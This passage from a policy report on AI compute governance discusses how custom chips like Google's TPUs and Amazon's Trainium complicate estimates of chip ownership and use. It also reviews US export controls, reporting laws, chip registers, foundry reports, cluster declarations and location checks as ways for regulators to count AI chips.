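Smuggling adds to the problem. In April 2026 Epoch AI added a separate estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China. The estimate for 2024 and 2025 spans a more than fivefold range, from 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e. When Google or Amazon installs its own chips in its own data centers, smugglers have much less opportunity to divert them.

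The published ranges support this argument. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs is a factor of 1.22 in either direction, compared with 1.29 for both Google's and Meta's Nvidia GPUs. If Google bought TPUs instead of GPUs, outsiders would know slightly more about what it owned. That advantage disappears if the true range for TPUs is closer to 1.5. The advantage is larger for Amazon, because the Trainium2 count is probably accurate to within about 10 percent, while Amazon's share of Nvidia's revenue could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 15 percent.

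The argument was strong for 2025 but is weaker now, because other companies own some of Google's TPUs. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that Google decided to sell TPU systems to several outside companies, and names Anthropic and Meta as large customers. Broadcom was delivering TPUs for Anthropic by the quarter ending in August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

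Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. It assumes Anthropic will own about 600,000 out of a total of over 4 million. Broadcom shipped only about 1.3 million in the two quarters to early August, so the total may be lower than Epoch assumes and Anthropic's share may be above 20 percent.

The share could soon be much larger. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* says Anthropic will need 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. Broadcom plans to ship about 10 gigawatts to all its customers in 2027, so Anthropic would take about half.

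Ownership is also becoming harder to define. Millward reports that Broadcom is working with Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Epoch AI handles such arrangements informally. It usually assigns chips to the technology company that controls them, even if investors own part of the data center, but it assigns rented cloud capacity to the cloud company. A long lease from an investment fund falls between these two cases, so two careful estimators could agree on every fact about Anthropic's TPUs and still list different owners.

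Custom chips are probably still easier to trace than the quarter of Nvidia's output with no named owner. The outside buyers are few, and their orders are so large that Broadcom's executives discuss them with investors. But estimators now have to divide TPUs among several companies using partial disclosures, much as they do with Nvidia's GPUs. They will have to do the same with Trainium if Amazon starts selling it in late 2027 as planned.

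### Who uses the chips

It is often hard to tell who uses a chip from who owns it. AI developers rent much of their computing power, and the largest owners rent chips to their own competitors. Forecasters of AI progress usually care more about the developers than the owners, because the developers train the models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025:

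| Developer | Use (H100e) | Range either way | Main chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 1.13 | Nvidia | Its own large data centers |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.32 | Nvidia | Power figures it disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.43 | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.59 | TPU | Estimated share of Google's chips |
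| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.64 | Nvidia, AMD | Estimated share of Meta's chips |

The estimate for Meta's lab is the least certain, even though Meta relied mostly on merchant chips. Meta does not say how it divides them between its lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company disclosed its power use. On this evidence, what companies disclose affects accuracy more than the type of chip they use.

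A perfect count of Google's chips would do little to improve estimates of Google DeepMind's computing power. Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned, estimates that 69 percent was running, and assigns 46 percent of that to DeepMind. DeepMind's share could plausibly be from 32 to 67 percent. Google has said that about half of its AI computing power serves its cloud business, but that half includes outside customers and companies that use DeepMind's own models.

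If Google published the exact number and type of every chip it owned, the range for DeepMind would shrink only from 1.59 to about 1.55. If DeepMind's use of computing power kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, a forecast of when it would reach a given amount would still be uncertain by about four months in either direction.

Amazon's ownership of Trainium has the same limitation. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips accounted for 35 to 70 percent of the power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic could therefore have been using about 40 to 80 percent of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

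One company can own chips that another uses, whether the chips are custom or Nvidia's. For example, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, which contains Nvidia GPUs, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user.

Custom chips make it harder to estimate a developer's computing power from its spending. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42 percent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. If both companies had paid the same for each unit of computing power, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e. The estimate based on electrical power is 1.19 million H100e.

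Cheaper TPUs and Trainium chips may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year. Estimates based on power are less sensitive to the choice of chip. In Epoch AI's model, raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

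## What do regulators lose, and what could they require instead?

Regulators know more about some of the AI chips their countries export than about those installed at home. The US Commerce Department learns the quantities and recipients of shipments licensed under export controls, but none of the main US and EU reporting laws requires Google or Amazon to report how many chips it has installed domestically. Officials must estimate those numbers from the same company accounts, company statements and satellite images as everyone else, and their estimates become less accurate as custom chips make up a larger share of the total. Unlike forecasters, governments can order companies to report these figures.

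### What export controls record

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls on AI chips. A company that applies for an export license must state the product, quantity, value and recipient. It must also keep its export records for five years and show them to BIS on request.

The rules apply even if nobody buys the chips, so Google is exporting TPUs when it sends them from the United States to its own data center abroad. But exports to many destinations need no license, so BIS may learn little about those shipments. A shipment from the United States usually requires a U.S. customs filing, but TPUs sent straight from Asia to a data center in Finland would not.

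| Chips | What US officials routinely receive | What they otherwise rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Any chips exported under a license | Product, quantity, value, recipient | – |
| US companies' own chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore | Reports, since November 2026 | Satellite images, permits |
| US companies' own chips in most allied countries | Customs filings, if the chips leave from the United States | Satellite images, company statements |
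| Nvidia chips in the United States | No general count | Nvidia's accounts |
| Custom chips in the United States | No general count | Broadcom's accounts, Amazon's statements |

One rule does require some information about domestic sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since January 2026 BIS has considered exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. BIS would learn about TPUs this way only if someone applied to sell them to China.

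License records also have gaps when companies are unsure whether they need a license. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. That left doubt about whether shipments to Chinese companies' data centers outside China needed licenses. A year later, BIS (2026) stated that they did. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it was unclear how many chips companies had exported in the meantime.

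### The rule of November 19, 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. BIS had held since 2009 that remote computing was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data center in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese customer without applying for a license.

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), largely closes this gap. It requires a license to ship advanced chips to an overseas data center if the shipper knows that the site will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP):

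TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each operation

An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The table shows how few chips it takes to reach the threshold, using the specifications and power figures given earlier.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 1.1 megawatts |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 0.6 megawatts |
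| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | 325 | 0.6 megawatts |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,400 | 1,150 | 1.0 megawatts |

The rule covers custom chips. It applies to classes of chips that BIS defines by performance, and Morrison Foerster's list of those classes contains no exception for chips a company designs for itself. If Google served a Chinese company with 400 TPU v7s in Singapore, it would face the same requirement as a neocloud with 400 B200s. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips across connected sites.

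Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Their applications should give BIS its first broad record of these arrangements. The record will be incomplete because the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

A separate part of the rule may reveal more about custom chips. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a license, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipper files reports. If those reports list chip models and quantities, BIS will know how many new TPUs Google installs in these countries.

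Congress has been working on the same problem. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on renting chips through the cloud.

The November rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required much more counting. For most countries, the Diffusion Rule capped chips for companies without special authorization at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100e. Companies with the broadest authorization could have placed no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. To enforce the 7 percent limit, BIS would have needed to know each company's worldwide total, including its custom chips.

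### Do reporting laws require chip counts?

Several laws require companies to report something related to computing power, but none of those in the table requires a count of a company's chips.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Closest thing to a chip count |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Operations used to train a model |
| EU data center energy reporting | In force | IT power of sites of 500 kilowatts or more |
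| California's SB 53 | In force | Applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Uses the same 10²⁶ threshold |
| US reporting rule for large clusters | Proposed in 2024, never adopted | Would have covered clusters above a set computing power |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and document the computing power it used. The Commission can't tell from those figures how many chips a company has. If chips run at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, a company could perform 10²⁶ operations with about 16,000 H100e in 90 days or 49,000 in 30 days. It could also have many more chips doing other work.

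The EU's energy reports cover whole data centers, including their IT power and electricity use. A site with 340 H100s is large enough to be covered. But to estimate a site's computing power, a regulator would also need to know which chips it uses, because the choice of chip can double a building's computing power, as the Omaha example showed. The public sees even less of this data, because the EU publishes national and EU totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

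SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A chip owner that does not train frontier models falls outside both laws, no matter how many chips it rents to others.

### Unit counts in company accounts

China's securities regulator already requires listed manufacturers to publish production and sales volumes in their annual reports. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported producing 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. Huawei, which is not listed, does not publish such figures, and estimates of its 2025 output differ fourfold.

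Cambricon's report gives only totals across all product lines, so Epoch AI still uses revenue and outside estimates to divide the chips among models. But the total limits how large any mistake can be. Even if every unit sold had matched an H100, Cambricon's sales would have added only about 0.6 percent to the world's AI compute stock at the end of 2025.

Copying the Chinese requirement would not work for Google or Amazon, because they mostly keep their chips instead of selling them. They would have to report the chips they received or installed, broken down by model, because a total chip count is a poor guide to computing power. A clear definition of "chip" would prevent confusion like that over Nvidia's 6 million Blackwells.

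Reporting chip counts should cost companies little, since they already track expensive equipment for their accounts, and Amazon has voluntarily published a count of Trainium2. But they would lose some secrecy. If Google published the number of v7s it bought, rivals could learn its capacity and estimate the price it negotiated with Broadcom. A regulator could reduce the harm by delaying publication or keeping the most detailed figures confidential.

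*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed system that covers how companies use their chips. An AI developer would log the chip type and hours of every job, convert them to a common unit such as H100e, and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The logs would cover TPUs and Trainium as well as GPUs.

The logs would also have to cover idle chips, so an auditor could compare the logs with a chip count. A company with 500,000 chips would have to account for 168 million chip-hours every two weeks. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to hide something.

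Caps on the share of computing power used to make models more capable are meant to slow AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates in its summary that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, by a year.

A cap like this works only if auditors know about all the chips. Suppose a company declares 1 million H100e and uses 150,000 of them, exactly 15 percent, to improve its models. If it also uses 200,000 undeclared H100e for that work, the true share is 29 percent. Outside estimates would probably miss the extra chips, because for most developers those estimates are uncertain by more than 20 percent either way.

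Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie or move work to computers outside the reporting system. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a new law with stronger penalties. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such measurements.

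### A chip register

With a register, regulators could track individual chips instead of relying on totals. Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested an international register in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The manufacturer would give each chip an identification number and record its first owner, and later owners would record any transfer.

A chip register would work for custom chips if it started at the factory. A register that recorded only sales would miss Trainium, which Amazon makes for itself. It could also miss TPUs if officials treated Broadcom's deliveries to Google as contract manufacturing rather than sales.

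The number of entries would be manageable. Epoch AI's estimates imply that companies will receive about 10 million Nvidia GPUs and TPUs in 2026, fewer than the new cars Americans register in a year. Inspections would cost more than the database, but they would not need to cover every chip. If 5 percent of a company's registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, they would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

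Officials would have to decide who must register a chip. In its guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS recognized that one company might own a data center, another own the chips in it, another keep them secure and another use them, and it wanted the owner of the chips to apply for authorization. For Anthropic's leased TPUs, the owner might be an investment fund that knows little about how Anthropic uses them, so a useful register would need to list the user as well.

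A dishonest owner could leave some chips off the list. Random inspections start from the list, so they can't find those chips. Inspectors would need an independent count from the factories.

### Reports from foundries and packagers

BIS already requires chip foundries to vet new customers and report on transactions with those that pose a higher risk of diversion (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

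The rule presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if a trusted packager confirms that the finished product has few enough transistors. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that a limit of 40 billion will apply to some chips from 2029. The November 2026 rule left some foreign designers with fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

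These reports contain little information about the largest chip programs, because BIS put Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Broadcom and Nvidia on its list of approved designers. BIS could extend the reports to every customer and ask TSMC how many packages of each AI chip it completed. That would replace the uncertain packaging calculation with a direct count that works equally well for GPUs and custom chips. TSMC's records could settle the disagreement between Epoch AI and JP Morgan over Google's packaging, and could also help the Securities and Exchange Commission check Nvidia's sales.

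TSMC must already track what it makes for each customer, so compiling the reports should take little extra work. Getting TSMC to share them could be harder. During a worldwide chip shortage in 2021, the Commerce Department asked chip companies for supply chain data. TSMC responded but said it had not disclosed customer-specific information. That request was voluntary, however, and foundries that use US technology already have to follow BIS's export rules. BIS could also keep the figures confidential.

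Factory reports would still leave gaps. Officials would need batch numbers to avoid counting a package twice when TSMC starts it and Amkor finishes it. They would also need reports from Intel and Samsung as those companies took on more of the work. US officials could not reliably use a US rule to get figures from China's own foundries, and no factory report would show which data center received a chip.

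### Declarations of large clusters

In September 2024, BIS proposed that US companies report every quarter on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. At 8-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations per second is about 50,000 H100e. BIS never adopted the rule, which relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

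The definition would have covered custom chips, because it was based on computing power and connections. Amazon's New Carlisle site, with 818,000 H100e, would have far exceeded the threshold. Google's first building in Omaha, with about 40,000 H100e, would have been below it if BIS had counted the building alone.

BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be affected and estimated the total burden at about 5,000 hours a year. That is little work for companies that spend billions of dollars on data centers, but the threshold would have missed many smaller sites. A company just below the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

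BIS could lower the threshold or count linked sites together, as it does in the November 2026 rule. A much lower threshold would bring many more organizations into the system. In a 2025 draft international agreement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, proposed monitoring clusters above just 16 H100e. That threshold might make sense for a treaty to halt AI development, but it would be excessive for a regulator that only wanted to estimate national capacity.

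Declarations could also help foreign spies or saboteurs if the details leaked. The locations of many of the largest sites are already public, though, and BIS could store information about their chips and customers separately.

### Location checks

Location checks are meant to find smuggled chips. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is for a trusted server to send a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

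maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slower response doesn't prove the chip is farther away, since a poor connection could also cause the delay.

Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025. Google and Amazon could build a similar feature into their own chips. But they would control both the keys and the chips being checked, so an independent body would have to test the system. Location checks would be more useful for TPUs that Google sells to others, because buyers could move or resell them.

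Checking the location of existing chips could be fairly cheap if they already contained secure keys, but chips without them might need new hardware. Some customers may fear that location checks could let the US government spy on them or turn off their chips. In July 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. A location check needs only a signed reply and an accurate clock, so designers could leave out any way to read data or disable the chip. Outside experts would still need to confirm that the chips had no such functions.

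Location checks can't provide a full count, because an owner can keep a chip disconnected. They also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented GPUs in Malaysia, the GPUs would pass every location check, and BIS would need the customer records covered by its November rule to find out who was using them.

### How much do chip counts matter to regulators?

A chip count is less informative when better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.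 Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

At 40 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 1,600 H100e for 90 days. The world total at the end of 2025 was uncertain by several million H100e, so no estimate of the world's AI compute stock could reveal a run of this size.

*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, not all of them, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

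Small clusters may also benefit less from better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements work better in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a new method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

Companies need far more computing power to develop a model than to train the final version. They use the extra computing power to test new ideas, generate data and run the AI systems that help with research. McCandlish also said that computing power is still an important foundation for AI research and development, according to IT之家.

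Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to measure its importance. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the figure falls below 50 percent after accounting for growth in research computing power, and that this strengthens the case for regulating that computing power. His argument uses a simple model:

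speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, a company that doubles its research computing power without adding labor makes progress 37 percent faster. A regulator that misjudges that computing power by a factor of 1.5 therefore misjudges the speed of progress by a factor of 1.2. Even a rough count of a company's chips could be useful, provided the regulator also knew how many were used for research.

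In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a chip count misses, but it leaves out gains from later training. Regulators would also depend on companies to report it. A chip count could help them judge whether a company had enough computing power for a large model it had not disclosed.
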